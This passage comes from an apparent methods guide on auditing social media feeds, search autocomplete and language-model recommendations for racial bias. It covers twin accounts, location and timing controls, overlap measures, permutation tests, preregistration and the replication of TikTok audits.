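Someone with nine tweets, 99 followers and 500 impressions scores 500 ÷ (10 × 100) = 0.5. The team called a user "amplified" if this score was above the US median. Dividing by followers makes small and large accounts easier to compare, but if past recommendations brought Black users fewer followers, it also hides that harm.

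The first measure was a regression relating the share of amplified users in a county to the share of its residents who were Black, with a separate regression for white residents. With counties weighted by their number of Twitter users, the share of amplified users was about 1.5 points lower in a county with 10 percentage points more white residents, and about 0.5 points higher in a county with 10 points more Black residents. The study describes the second result as not significant, but its published 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.7 points excludes zero. The relationship is still very weak, because the Black share of the population explained less than 1% of the variation between counties.

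For the second measure, the researchers split the counties at the median for each racial group and compared how the share of amplified users was distributed in the two halves. They used the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It was 0.17 for the split by Black population and 0.19 for the split by white population. The distance does not show which half received more exposure.

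Neither measure can establish how Twitter treated Black and white individuals. In this invented example, the county with more Black users has more amplified users, although Black users are less likely to be amplified in both counties:

| | Black users amplified | White users amplified | All users amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A: 600 Black, 400 white | 300 (50%) | 260 (65%) | 56% |
| County B: 200 Black, 800 white | 70 (35%) | 400 (50%) | 47% |

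Something else about County A raises exposure for everyone. That factor could plausibly be whether the county is urban or rural, which Belli and colleagues did not control for. They also compared Twitter users with census figures for all residents, although the Black share of a county's Twitter users may be quite different. They published the county data, so other researchers could add an urban-rural measure. This would make the comparison between counties fairer, but it wouldn't identify the race of the amplified users.

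### Facebook's News Feed and friend suggestions

Researchers can get closer to measuring individual treatment by looking at real users' screens. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) examined whether Facebook favours people of the user's own race. They recruited 662 US users, who shared their screens on Zoom while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in News Feed and the perceived race of each person who posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post. For 436 of the users, the team also recorded the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know, which recommends new friends.

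News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user had rated equally. People You May Know showed no detectable difference, and the 95% interval excluded an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places. In a repeat with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, the advantage in News Feed was 1.11 places. People You May Know again showed no detectable difference, though with a much wider margin of error.

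The assistants' labels for the users exactly matched the users' own answers 85% of the time, but the team had no such check for the people who posted. If 85% of the labels for each group were right and the errors were random, the true News Feed gap would be about 1.19 ÷ 0.70 = 1.7 places. The same correction would raise the upper limit for friend suggestions only to about 0.27. Random labelling errors of this size would therefore not explain the difference between the two systems.

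Agan and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People scroll and react to posts quickly, and quick choices tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones. An algorithm that learns from quick reactions may therefore favour people of the user's own race more than the user wants. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents described their choices about friend suggestions as more deliberate than their choices about posts.

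The team tested this explanation in an experiment where 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names were assigned at random to signal race and gender. Participants who had plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name matched their own group, and those under time pressure were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices. In a second experiment with 753 white men, time pressure did not clearly increase the participants' own bias, but the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased (3.3 places against 1.9).

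The experiments make the explanation plausible, but the Facebook comparison is weaker evidence for it. News Feed ranks posts by existing friends, while People You May Know suggests new friends, and the two systems probably use different data. Users also rated different things, namely how much they wanted to see a post and how familiar they were with a suggested friend. News Feed may have responded to closer ties between friends of the same race that the ratings did not capture. The own-race advantage remained for posts by people outside the family, so family ties alone don't explain it, but closer friendships might.

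### Assigning race at random to the people recommended

Auditors can avoid labelling errors by inventing the people and assigning their names at random. Gillani and Baig asked seven language models to choose one of five invented family doctors (*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, August 2026). They randomly varied each doctor's name, patient rating, fee, experience and other details. Since a doctor with a Black-sounding name was no more likely than any other to have a low rating or a high fee, those details could not explain a difference in selection rates between groups. With five doctors to choose from, the average selection rate was 20%.

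| Change | Effect on the chance of selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Black-signalling name instead of white | +1.3 |
| Hispanic-signalling name instead of white | +2.8 |
| South Asian-signalling name instead of white | +2.9 |
| East Asian-signalling name instead of white | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |

The models slightly favoured most of the minority groups, the opposite of what hiring experiments with human employers have typically found. The names mattered far less than ratings or fees. Ethnicity appeared in no more than 0.03% of the models' stated reasons, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the effect.

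Gillani and Baig used four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. Their planned check that names within a combination produced similar results failed, so another set of names might give different averages. They tested six small open models and GPT-4o mini, none of which is among the strongest assistants now available. In a small pilot, four Claude models chose the doctors with East Asian names 31–36% of the time, those with white names 12–19% and those with Black names 9–13%. Each model was given only 50 sets of doctors, but the results suggest that the pattern in the main audit may not hold for other models.

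Random assignment also removes differences that affect real doctors. If prejudiced patients lowered a Black doctor's rating from 4.7 to 4.3, the main results imply that the doctor's chance of selection would fall by about 23 points, far more than the 1.3 points gained from the name. An audit of real doctors could therefore find that Black doctors get less exposure, even though the experiment correctly finds a small preference for Black-sounding names.

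## Separating a racial difference from location, history and chance

A gap between "Black" and "white" accounts, or between the suggestions for two group terms, may have nothing to do with race. Search engines and feeds change constantly, and two people who do the same thing often get different lists. Most methods for ruling out other causes come from audits of web search results, often on political topics, but they also work for autocomplete and, with some changes, for feeds.

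| Cause | How it could create a false racial gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A script types the queries about one group a day later, after a news event | Send matching queries at the same moment |
| Location | The "Black" accounts use addresses in Atlanta, the "white" ones in Boston | Use addresses in one place, or assign them at random |
| Device and browser | One group runs on phones, the other on laptops | Use the same device and browser settings |
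| Language | Only the "Hispanic" accounts have a Spanish setting | Use one setting, unless language is the race signal |
| Login state and stored history | One group has older accounts | Create and train all accounts on the same schedule |
| Carry-over | A query about crime comes just before the queries about one group | Open a fresh session for each query, wait between queries and randomise their order |
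| Platform experiments | The company tests a new ranking on a few accounts, most of them in one group | Run many accounts per group, including twins |
| Server differences | Requests reach data centres that hold different versions of the index | Send all requests to one server address |
| Random ranking | The system varies its lists for everyone | Run twin accounts |

Some of these causes, such as random ranking, affect all accounts alike and only add noise, which the auditor can measure with twin accounts. Others, such as location, can shift a whole group of accounts in one direction. Comparing twin accounts does not reveal this shift, because both twins have the same location. To prevent it, the auditor has to match the two groups on such factors or assign addresses and devices to accounts at random.

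### Where the standard controls come from

Guha and colleagues used an early version of the twin design to test online adverts. They posed as one user twice, to measure the noise, and as a second user once, as Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*. They found that a profile of a gay man received many more adverts for nursing schools, a link that someone who only read the adverts could easily have missed.

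*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) adapted this approach to Google and Bing. The researchers ran their experiments in 2012 and 2013 and published a first version of the paper in 2013. In each experiment, all accounts sent the same query at the same time to the same server address. They also sent it from the same block of internet addresses, except in tests of location. Each experiment included a control account set up exactly like one of the others.

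The team found that one Google search could influence the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up shops in Hawaii, even though the request came from Boston. To measure how long this effect lasted, the team searched for "touring" in one browser, and for "test" followed by "touring" in another. When the second browser's two searches were less than ten minutes apart, its results for "touring" included pages about Turing tests, and only about seven of ten results matched the first browser's. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the team waited 11 minutes between queries. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang, 2015) used the same waiting time and the fixed server address.

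With 11-minute gaps between queries, the YouTube audit's 336 queries would take about 61 hours on one browser. The 11-minute figure also describes Google's search results in 2012, and Bing showed no carry-over from one query to the next. Auditors of a current search box should therefore repeat the test by typing a query alone in one browser and after a related query in another, varying the wait between the two.

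Few traits of an account changed its search results. The researchers compared lists of results using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results across both lists. Accounts in different US states had an average overlap of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. Logging in to Google did not change which results appeared, but it changed the position of about two of them compared with a browser that cleared its cookies. The browser, operating system, age and gender made no measurable difference.

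The study also tested race. Quantcast, a web analytics firm, published estimates of which groups visited a website more than average. The team used these to give accounts a history of sites popular with white, Black, Asian or Hispanic visitors. Depending on the experiment, an account searched for the sites' names, clicked on them in the results or visited them directly. Over 30 days, the accounts' results for 120 ordinary queries differed from each other no more than the results of identical accounts did. This is evidence against strong personalisation by race at the time. However, each experiment had only one account per racial group, the queries concerned subjects such as gadgets, clothing brands and health, and the team published no figures for ethnicity. Hannák and colleagues caution that their method can detect personalisation but cannot show that there is none.

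A mishap in the same study shows how a mismatch in location could produce a false racial gap. Of 22 machines rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia, nine received Google results with links to British websites. All nine had IP addresses in the same block, which Google had probably placed in the UK by mistake. If an auditor had run the "Black" accounts on those nine machines and the "white" accounts on the other 13, twins within each group would have received closely matching results, and the gap between the groups would have looked like convincing evidence of racial bias. Auditors can check where the platform places each address. They can also check that the browser does not reveal its true location, as *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* did with a website that tests for such leaks.

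### How far apart two searches can be

Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) studied location more closely in *Location, Location, Location*, partly because it can stand in for race and income. They gave Google's mobile site GPS coordinates for 59 places: 22 US states, 22 Ohio counties, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in Ohio's most populous county. They sent every query twice at the same moment from each place.

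In a preliminary test, 50 computers across the country reported the same coordinates to Google, and 94% of their search results were identical. Google was evidently relying on the coordinates rather than the computers' IP addresses. An auditor who tests phones therefore has to match their reported GPS positions as well as their IP addresses.

The amount of noise depended on the query, so a noise floor measured on one kind of query may be wrong for another. Twins' results differed noticeably for generic local terms such as "school", but less for brand names such as "Starbucks". Maps caused about a quarter of the noise in local searches, mostly because a map appeared for one twin and not for the other. After subtracting the noise, 18–34% of results for local queries varied with location. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences between places were barely larger than those between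 twins.

Some of the 15 voting districts received similar results. The team compared this pattern with 25 characteristics of the districts, including ethnic composition, and found no correlation that explained it. They concluded that Google does not appear to use demographic features when it adapts results to a location. This conclusion is too strong, because 15 districts in one county could reveal only a strong relationship. The pattern also came from searches for places such as banks and restaurants, where racial stereotypes are unlikely to appear.

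Location also affects feeds. In Boeker and Urman's experiments on TikTok, the feeds of two accounts in the United States had more posts in common than those of an American and a Canadian account, and location affected feeds more than the language setting did. The YouTube audit covered its five states one after another, so time may explain some of the differences between them.

### What a logged-out browser leaves in place

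Auditors often work logged out to avoid personalisation. This removes the account's history and, if the browser also deletes its cookies, the identifier that links visits. But each request still comes from an IP address, and the browser normally sends its type, operating system and preferred language. Bennett, Radlinski and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring and Using Location Metadata to Personalize Web Search*, point out that a search engine can easily obtain even a first-time visitor's approximate location and use it to personalise results. Hannák and colleagues found that carry-over, where one search affects the results of the next, can also occur on Google without an account.

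Results from a clean browser may not match what logged-in people see. Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and had two new accounts repeat each person's searches at the same time. After subtracting the differences between the two new accounts, they attributed differences in 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing to personalisation. Although all the requests went through the same internet address, Google showed some people shops in other places, presumably because it had other information about them.

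A logged-out audit tests what a system offers someone it knows little about, which makes it a reasonable way to compare suggestions for "Black" and "white" as group terms. To test whether Black and white users receive different suggestions, an auditor needs logged-in accounts with race signals. Running the same queries both ways helps locate the cause, because a gap that appears only after logging in probably depends on information in the account.

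### Running hundreds of identical agents

Hannák and colleagues used one control account per experiment. Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, doubted that one was enough. On 26 February 2020 they ran 200 agents, programs that imitate a person's browsing, with about 33 on each of six search engines. All the agents worked from the same region, started each search at the same time and cleared their browsers afterwards. Identical agents still received different results on every engine. For "us elections", only Yahoo in the Chrome browser gave all its agents the same top ten results, though in varying order.

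The agents also searched for "coronavirus" that day. As Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) report in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Google's top ten results were consistent but its lower results were less so, while Yahoo and Baidu mostly showed the same results in different orders. Results for "coronavirus" varied more than those for "US elections", perhaps because the topic was new. News could affect a racial audit in the same way. For example, after a police shooting, results for queries about Black people might become noisier than those for queries about other groups, so the auditor should measure noise separately for each group.

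*Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) applied the method to race, with 200 agents searching for images on the same six engines. Running many copies of each search makes an auditor less likely to mistake one random selection of pictures for bias. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024) used 360 agents, 40 for each search engine in each location. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) and *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) also ran agents simultaneously to deal with random variation.

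Using many automated agents does not help if some fail more often than others. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes 15 data collections with up to 720 agents. In one of them, 99% of the agents using Firefox retrieved Google's text results, compared with 30% of those using Chrome, which Google more often detected as bots. In *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), the Russian search engine Yandex returned results to all 34 agents for some queries but to only ten for others. If one group's queries ran mostly in Chrome, more of them would fail, and the group would appear to have fewer suggestions.

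Ulloa and colleagues recommend moving each agent from one search engine to the next, so that no engine's results depend on a particular set of IP addresses. In an autocomplete audit, each machine can likewise type the queries about every group. A sock puppet account that keeps changing its address looks suspicious, so the auditor should give each one a fixed address, chosen at random, before assigning the race signals.

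Blocking still limits such audits. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) placed five identical bots in each location for searches about the European Parliament election, but not all of them returned results every time. For the US presidential election, the researchers had fewer addresses, so they used one bot per location in each round and repeated the rounds. This reduces the risk of blocking, but leaves no identical bot in the same place at the same time for comparison. A difference between two places in one round could therefore be due to chance, and comparing rounds adds the effect of time.

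### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose an auditor compares lists of ten items. Two twin accounts share eight items, so there are 12 different items in total and the Jaccard overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. An account with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name share seven items, so the overlap is 7/13 = 0.54. Without the twin comparison, the auditor might attribute all three differing items to the names. But two of the three could be noise, since the twins' lists also differ by two items, which leaves one to attribute to the names.

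One such comparison is weak evidence even for that one item. If some pairs of twins share ten items and others share six, a pair that shares seven is unremarkable. The auditor needs many pairs, and should report the number of shared items along with the Jaccard overlap, because each lost item lowers the overlap by a different amount. Going from ten shared items to nine lowers it by 0.18, while going from eight to seven lowers it by 0.13.

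An auditor needs twin accounts in both groups to separate a racial difference from chance. Suppose two "white" accounts always receive the same ten items, two "Black" accounts share six on average, and a "Black" and a "white" account also share six on average. The "Black" accounts are then missing, on average, four of the ten items that every "white" account receives. An auditor who has twins only among the "Black" accounts would see six shared items in both comparisons and find no difference. With twins in both groups, the auditor would see that same-group pairs share eight items when averaged across the two groups, two more than the mixed pairs.

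Noise is much greater on some feeds. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of TikTok accounts that only scrolled, without liking or following anything, and 66–70% of the posts differed between the two accounts in a pair. With that much noise, a comparison of individual videos can easily miss a modest racial difference. Comparing categories, such as the share of the feed that management jobs fill, is usually better because two accounts may see different adverts for the same kind of work.

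### Why measures of order can disagree

The Jaccard overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap, which Urman and colleagues used alongside it, gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

A₁ is 1 if both lists start with the same item and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of the first two items that the lists have in common, A₃ the share of the first three, and so on. The auditor chooses p between 0 and 1, and a lower p gives more weight to the top of the lists. If two lists differ only in the order of the first two items, A₁ is 0 and all the other terms are 1, so RBO equals p, for example 0.8. If they differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth items, RBO is 0.996 for the same p. The Jaccard overlap is 1 in both cases.

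The two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. In this invented example, RBO uses p = 0.8, covers ten places, and is scaled so that identical lists score 1.

| Pair | Where the lists differ | Jaccard overlap | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | First two places | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Different race signals | Last three places | 0.54 | 0.98 |

The twins are more alike by Jaccard overlap, which suggests an effect of race, but the accounts with different race signals are more alike by RBO. Real twins can also agree on one measure but not another. In a test by Hannák and colleagues, identical Google searches had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.998 but a Kendall's tau of 0.88. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For ten results, 0.88 means about three of the 45 pairs were in the opposite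 order.

The auditor should choose a measure that fits the harm. When a search box shows all its suggestions at once, which suggestions appear may matter more than their order. For job adverts in a long feed, the order probably matters more, since many people never reach the end.

A measure of overlap shows how much two lists differ but not who benefits, as with the order of homes in the housing audit. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, searched Google for California's members of Congress in two rounds about a week apart. The top result changed for 30% of the queries, but the share likely to mislead users was 12% in both rounds. Two racial groups could likewise get quite different suggestions with the same number of insults, or share nine suggestions out of ten, with a slur as the tenth for only one group. An auditor can use overlap to decide where to look, but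 the result has to come from the portrayal gap, user gap or exposure ratio.

### Why accounts are the units of evidence

An account may receive hundreds of recommendations, but these are not independent evidence. If the account happens to like a management job early on, its later recommendations will probably include more management jobs. Treating each recommendation as a separate observation makes a result look far more certain than it is.

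Suppose an auditor runs 20 "Black" and 20 "white" accounts and collects 200 items from each account. Management jobs make up 10% of the items for the "Black" accounts (400 of 4,000) and 13% for the "white" accounts (520 of 4,000). Items from the same account have a correlation of 0.1. The test statistic z is the gap divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

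| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error if all items are independent | √(0.115 × 0.885 × 2/4,000) | 0.0071 |
| Naive z | 0.03 ÷ 0.0071 | 4.2 |
| Design effect | 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 | 20.9 |
| Corrected standard error | 0.0071 × √20.9 | 0.033 |
| Corrected z | 0.03 ÷ 0.033 | 0.9 |

The 0.115 is the average of the two rates. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 40,000 audits by the naive calculation, but in more than one in three by the corrected one, because the 4,000 items per group contain only as much information as 191 independent items. Doubling the items per account would raise the 191 to just 196, whereas doubling the accounts would raise it to 383.

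Whether the gap is significant depends heavily on the correlation. A value of 0.1 implies that some accounts see hardly any management jobs while others see more than 20%. At a correlation of 0.01, z would be 2.4 and the gap would be significant. Auditors can estimate the correlation from how much the accounts within each group vary. More simply, they can calculate one rate per account and compare the 20 rates in one group with the 20 in the other.

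In an autocomplete audit, the units may be query templates or first names. Sweeney's chi-squared test treated every search as independent, so comparing average rates between first names would have been more cautious.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test needs few assumptions about how the platform works, so Tschantz and colleagues recommend it for systems that researchers can't see inside. If the race signal had no effect, each account would have received the same items under the other label. The auditor can therefore shuffle the labels many times and count how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* used this test after randomly assigning browsers to treatments.

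In a small example, four "Black" accounts have feeds with 8%, 9%, 11% and 12% management jobs, an average of 10%. Four "white" accounts have 10%, 13%, 14% and 15%, an average of 13%. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight accounts to call "Black", and four of them give the "Black" group an average of 10% or lower. The p-value is 4/70 = 0.057 if the auditor predicted the direction of the gap, and 8/70 = 0.11 if a gap in either direction would have counted. With 20 accounts per group, there are more than 100 billion ways to assign the labels, so the auditor would use a random sample of perhaps 10,000.

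Eight accounts can provide only limited statistical evidence, however many tweets they collect. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) compared four accounts that read Twitter's personalised timeline with four that read the chronological one. Each account scrolled through about 30 tweets a day for about three weeks, for a total of roughly 5,000 tweets. The personalised timelines showed older and more popular tweets. With only eight accounts, though, a two-sided permutation test could not have given a p-value below 2/70, or 0.029. A follow-up project ran about 30 accounts for ten months.

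The auditor has to shuffle race labels between whole accounts rather than between single recommendations. If each machine ran one "Black" and one "white" account, the auditor should swap labels only within those pairs. Tschantz and colleagues warn that browsers running in parallel can affect one another, which would undermine the test. Repeating the whole experiment several times, with new accounts each time, makes such interference easier to detect.

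Overlap measures also need care because the pairs share accounts. Forty accounts form 780 pairs, and each account appears in 39 of them, so one odd account can lower many overlaps at once. A permutation test handles this if the auditor shuffles the accounts' labels and recalculates all the overlaps. Urman and colleagues instead used a mixed model, a regression that allows for the repeated use of each agent. *Novelty in news search* (Ulloa, 2023) used such models for repeated measurements over time.

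### Multiple comparisons, power and preregistration

Testing many outcomes makes false alarms likely, so the audit of X corrected for the number of tests. Comparing every pair among four racial groups takes six tests, and doing so for five kinds of content takes 30. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

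A strict threshold makes real differences harder to detect, so choosing one or two main outcomes is better. An auditor with many outcomes can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed findings that are false. This is reasonable when the audit is meant to find problems for further study, but less so when it will support a public accusation against a company.

Power is the chance that an audit will detect a real difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 13% in the earlier example, the auditor would need about 185 accounts per group instead of 20. If that is too expensive, the auditor could test only for larger gaps or reduce the variation between accounts, for example by giving them all the same viewing history.

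A non-significant result from a small audit is weak evidence that there is no gap. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3 to 9 percentage points. The true rate of management jobs could be 9 points higher for the "white" accounts, which would be nearly double the rate for the "Black" accounts. Reporting the interval shows how large a gap the audit could have missed.

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a racial audit, the plan should include the main outcome, the benchmark, the groups to compare, the number of accounts and the statistical test. It should also cover how to handle accounts that fail validation or lose access.

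The plan also needs an end date for data collection. An auditor who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Unexpected patterns are still worth reporting if the auditor labels them as exploratory and tests them again with new accounts.

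## Repeating the audit over time and across regions

Even a well-controlled audit covers one system in one place over a few days. Auditors can extend it in three ways. In a re-run, they use the same code and settings again within days. In a later repeat, they use the same design months or years afterwards, usually with updated code. In a transfer test, they test the claim on another platform or in another country, often with new queries.

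| | If the results agree | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | One odd collection did not produce the finding, though a mistake in the code would recur | Chance, a news event or an unrecorded setting affected at least one collection |
| Later repeat | The pattern has lasted, or has come back | The platform, its content or the auditors' own updates changed the result |
| Transfer test | The pattern does not depend on one company or country | The systems differ, or the queries mean different things in the two places |

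The YouTube autocomplete audit ran three times, a few days apart, but merging the three waves of results hid how well they agreed. If auditors publish every suggestion they collected, someone else can also rerun the analysis to catch errors in the arithmetic or the labels. This takes less work than repeating the audit and doesn't involve the platform.

### The attempt to reproduce earlier TikTok audits

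In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two sock-puppet audits of the For You feed, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues. They also borrowed a measure from a third, by Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues. These audits examined what personalises the feed, not race. The replication took about nine person-months over five months, much of it spent getting the audit to run.

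The code that Boeker and Urman published lacked essential parts, including the description of its database, which the team had to reconstruct. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not work. The papers omitted details such as how long a puppet should watch certain videos, and sometimes contradicted the code. In some of the earlier tests, puppets watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which could have trained the feed in the wrong direction.

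TikTok had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advert, far more than before. TikTok's web page structure differed between countries and changed several times during the study, and each change could break the script. Some of the original puppets had followed a sports event held that year, so the team gave its own puppets lasting interests such as pets, food and gaming.

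TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit. The proxy servers that gave the accounts their locations may have caused the bans. Some of these servers were not in the country the provider had stated.

The team collected its data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman did. Each of its 17 set-ups paired a control account with a second account that either was set up identically or differed in location, watch time, likes or follows. Most accounts went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

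| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Which action personalises the feed most? | Following | Watching for longer |
| Does watching more than 75% of a video have a stronger effect? | Hardly | Yes, mainly when the account played it four times |
| How similar are the feeds of identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |
| How much of the feed matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | 36% for chosen topics, 6% for chosen creators |

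The reversal on following may have occurred because TikTok's recommender never received the puppets' follows, not because the recommender changed. The researchers used European privacy law to request the data TikTok had recorded about the accounts. The viewing histories were almost entirely accurate, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used through the website, while those made in the app did appear. A racial audit that tries to train accounts by following Black creators on the website may therefore not train them at all.

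The fall in similarity from 35% to 10% is also hard to interpret. Boeker and Urman seem to have counted posts that appeared in both feeds, whereas the 2025 figure comes from comparing the videos' hashtags.

Even within the 2025 data, the choice of measure affected the conclusion. When the team compared complete sets of hashtags, control accounts in the United States were 25–38% similar to each other, and most accounts abroad scored about a tenth of that. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if any hashtag in one matched or was part of a hashtag in the other, as "cat" is in "cutecat". By that measure, the American accounts scored 80–90% with each other and most foreign accounts scored about 65%. The Ukrainian account scored lower, perhaps because many of its hashtags used another alphabet. Comparing hashtags between countries could therefore make a difference in language look like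 a difference in treatment.

When the team re-ran some set-ups with new accounts, it found no significant differences. The results were fairly stable over weeks but not over years. But the researchers had also changed the puppets' interests, watch times and code, so they could not attribute the long-term differences to TikTok alone.

Mosnar and colleagues recommend publishing complete code, exact settings and the recommended videos. Without the videos, nobody can later tell whether the algorithm changed or only the content did. They also call for continuous rather than one-off audits, coverage of several platforms, and sock-puppet accounts that behave more like real people. Such audits would be too expensive without automatic labelling. They also want platforms to stop banning accounts used for legitimate research.

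### Changes within two weeks

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, a study by researchers at the same institute, collected data in September 2025 and January 2026. It followed 68 accounts, set up to appear American, for up to 16 days each. Among the September accounts trained on US politics, videos matching their interests soon made up most of the feed. That share dropped to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days, apparently because TikTok was testing other topics, and then recovered. An auditor who collected the feed only on one of those days would have concluded that the training had failed.

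The two collections do not show how TikTok changed between September and January, because each September account supported one political side while the January accounts engaged with both. The January accounts received more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it, but this could be due to the new kind of account, the date or the news. Using at least one identical type of account in every wave would avoid this problem.

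### Why suggestions change

News can change what people search for overnight, and creators upload new videos every day. Companies replace their models, or remove particular suggestions after a journalist or researcher publicises them. These changes affect audit results in different ways, and an auditor can look for the differences by including queries unrelated to race.

| Cause | What usually changes | Useful comparison |
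|---|---|---|
| News | Suggestions about one event, which often fade within weeks | The same queries a month later |
| New content | Phrases from recent videos or posts, usually gradually | Upload dates of the top videos for each suggestion |
| New model or ranking | Many unrelated queries at once | Queries about plumbers, recipes or football |
| Removal after publicity | The publicised suggestions, while similar ones remain | Unpublished queries on the same stereotypes |

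None of these patterns is conclusive. A company may launch a new model in the same week as a scandal, and a news story about racist suggestions may prompt thousands of people to type them.

A fix made in one country may also not reach others. *Empire Amplifier*, the audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, notes that companies have corrected biases found by audits and suggests that the benefits are probably concentrated in Western countries. It did not measure this, but an auditor could test it by repeating the publicised queries in countries where the original findings received no coverage.

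### Telling a repair from a patched list

If an auditor publishes 100 queries and the company blocks the offensive suggestions for only those 100, repeating the audit with the same list will make the bias look fixed. To prevent this, the auditor can write 200 queries at the start, publish 100 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. A third set, made up of harmless queries about the same group such as "[group] recipes", shows whether the company has switched off all suggestions about that group. The numbers below are invented.

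| | Published queries with an insult | Secret queries with an insult | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| After a patch to the list | 2 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| After a block on the group term | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| After a broader repair | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

The last row does not show whether the company retrained its model or wrote a better filter. The result is much the same for users, although a filter may miss insults that become popular later.

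The secret set should include paraphrases of the published queries as well as different stereotypes. If "are [group] dirty" was published, "do [group] wash" tests whether the fix covers the stereotype or only the published wording. Misspellings and translations are worth adding, because Matlach and colleagues found that TikTok matched slurs to related words, translations and similar spellings. If results improve for the paraphrases but not for the other stereotypes, the company has probably fixed only one topic.

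The queries are never completely secret, since the company can see everything typed into its search box. Auditors can make them harder to pick out by typing them from different addresses and no more often than necessary. Before collecting results, they can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret list, a short code that would change if anyone edited the list. When they release the list, readers can check that the auditors did not pick the queries after seeing the results.

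### One TikTok model for ten countries?

A university thesis on TikTok's autocomplete is among the largest comparisons of suggestions about identity across borders. It analysed over 225,000 suggestions from more than 3,000 prompts in ten countries, scoring them for toxicity with Perspective, the classifier discussed earlier, and checking the scores against a sample labelled by people. Prompts with Black identity terms produced higher toxicity scores than those with white ones, and prompts about homosexual identities produced higher scores than those about heterosexual ones. Differences by gender were smaller. A suggestion's position among the top eight was only weakly related to its toxicity.

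Score distributions were similar in all ten countries. The thesis infers that TikTok probably runs one global model that hardly adapts to local conditions, though the similarity has several other possible explanations. If the inference is right, a single fix could help users everywhere, which would matter for regulators.

Results may look similar across countries because the prompts share a language. English prompts typed in Rome and Berlin may draw on the same pool of English searches, even if TikTok uses different models for Italian and German. Another possible reason is imperfect location control. If proxy servers were not where the provider said they were, as happened to Mosnar's team, or if TikTok relied on some other signal of location, some results attributed to different countries could have come from the same one.

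The toxicity score could also hide real differences between countries. One country's suggestions might mock Black people's hair and another's might call them criminals, yet both could have the same average score. And if the classifier scores text as more toxic just because it contains the word "Black", it will produce the same racial gap wherever the auditor types that word. A check against human labels rules this out only if it shows that the classifier's errors are similar for Black and white terms.

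A small experiment in two countries could separate some of these explanations. The auditor would type the same English prompts in Germany and Italy, then equivalent prompts in German and Italian, and finally a query with an obviously local answer, such as "train strike tomorrow". If the two countries share seven of eight suggestions for the English prompts but, after translation, only two for the German and Italian prompts, the shared language explains much of the similarity between the English results. If they share all eight suggestions for the train strike query, the location setting has probably failed.

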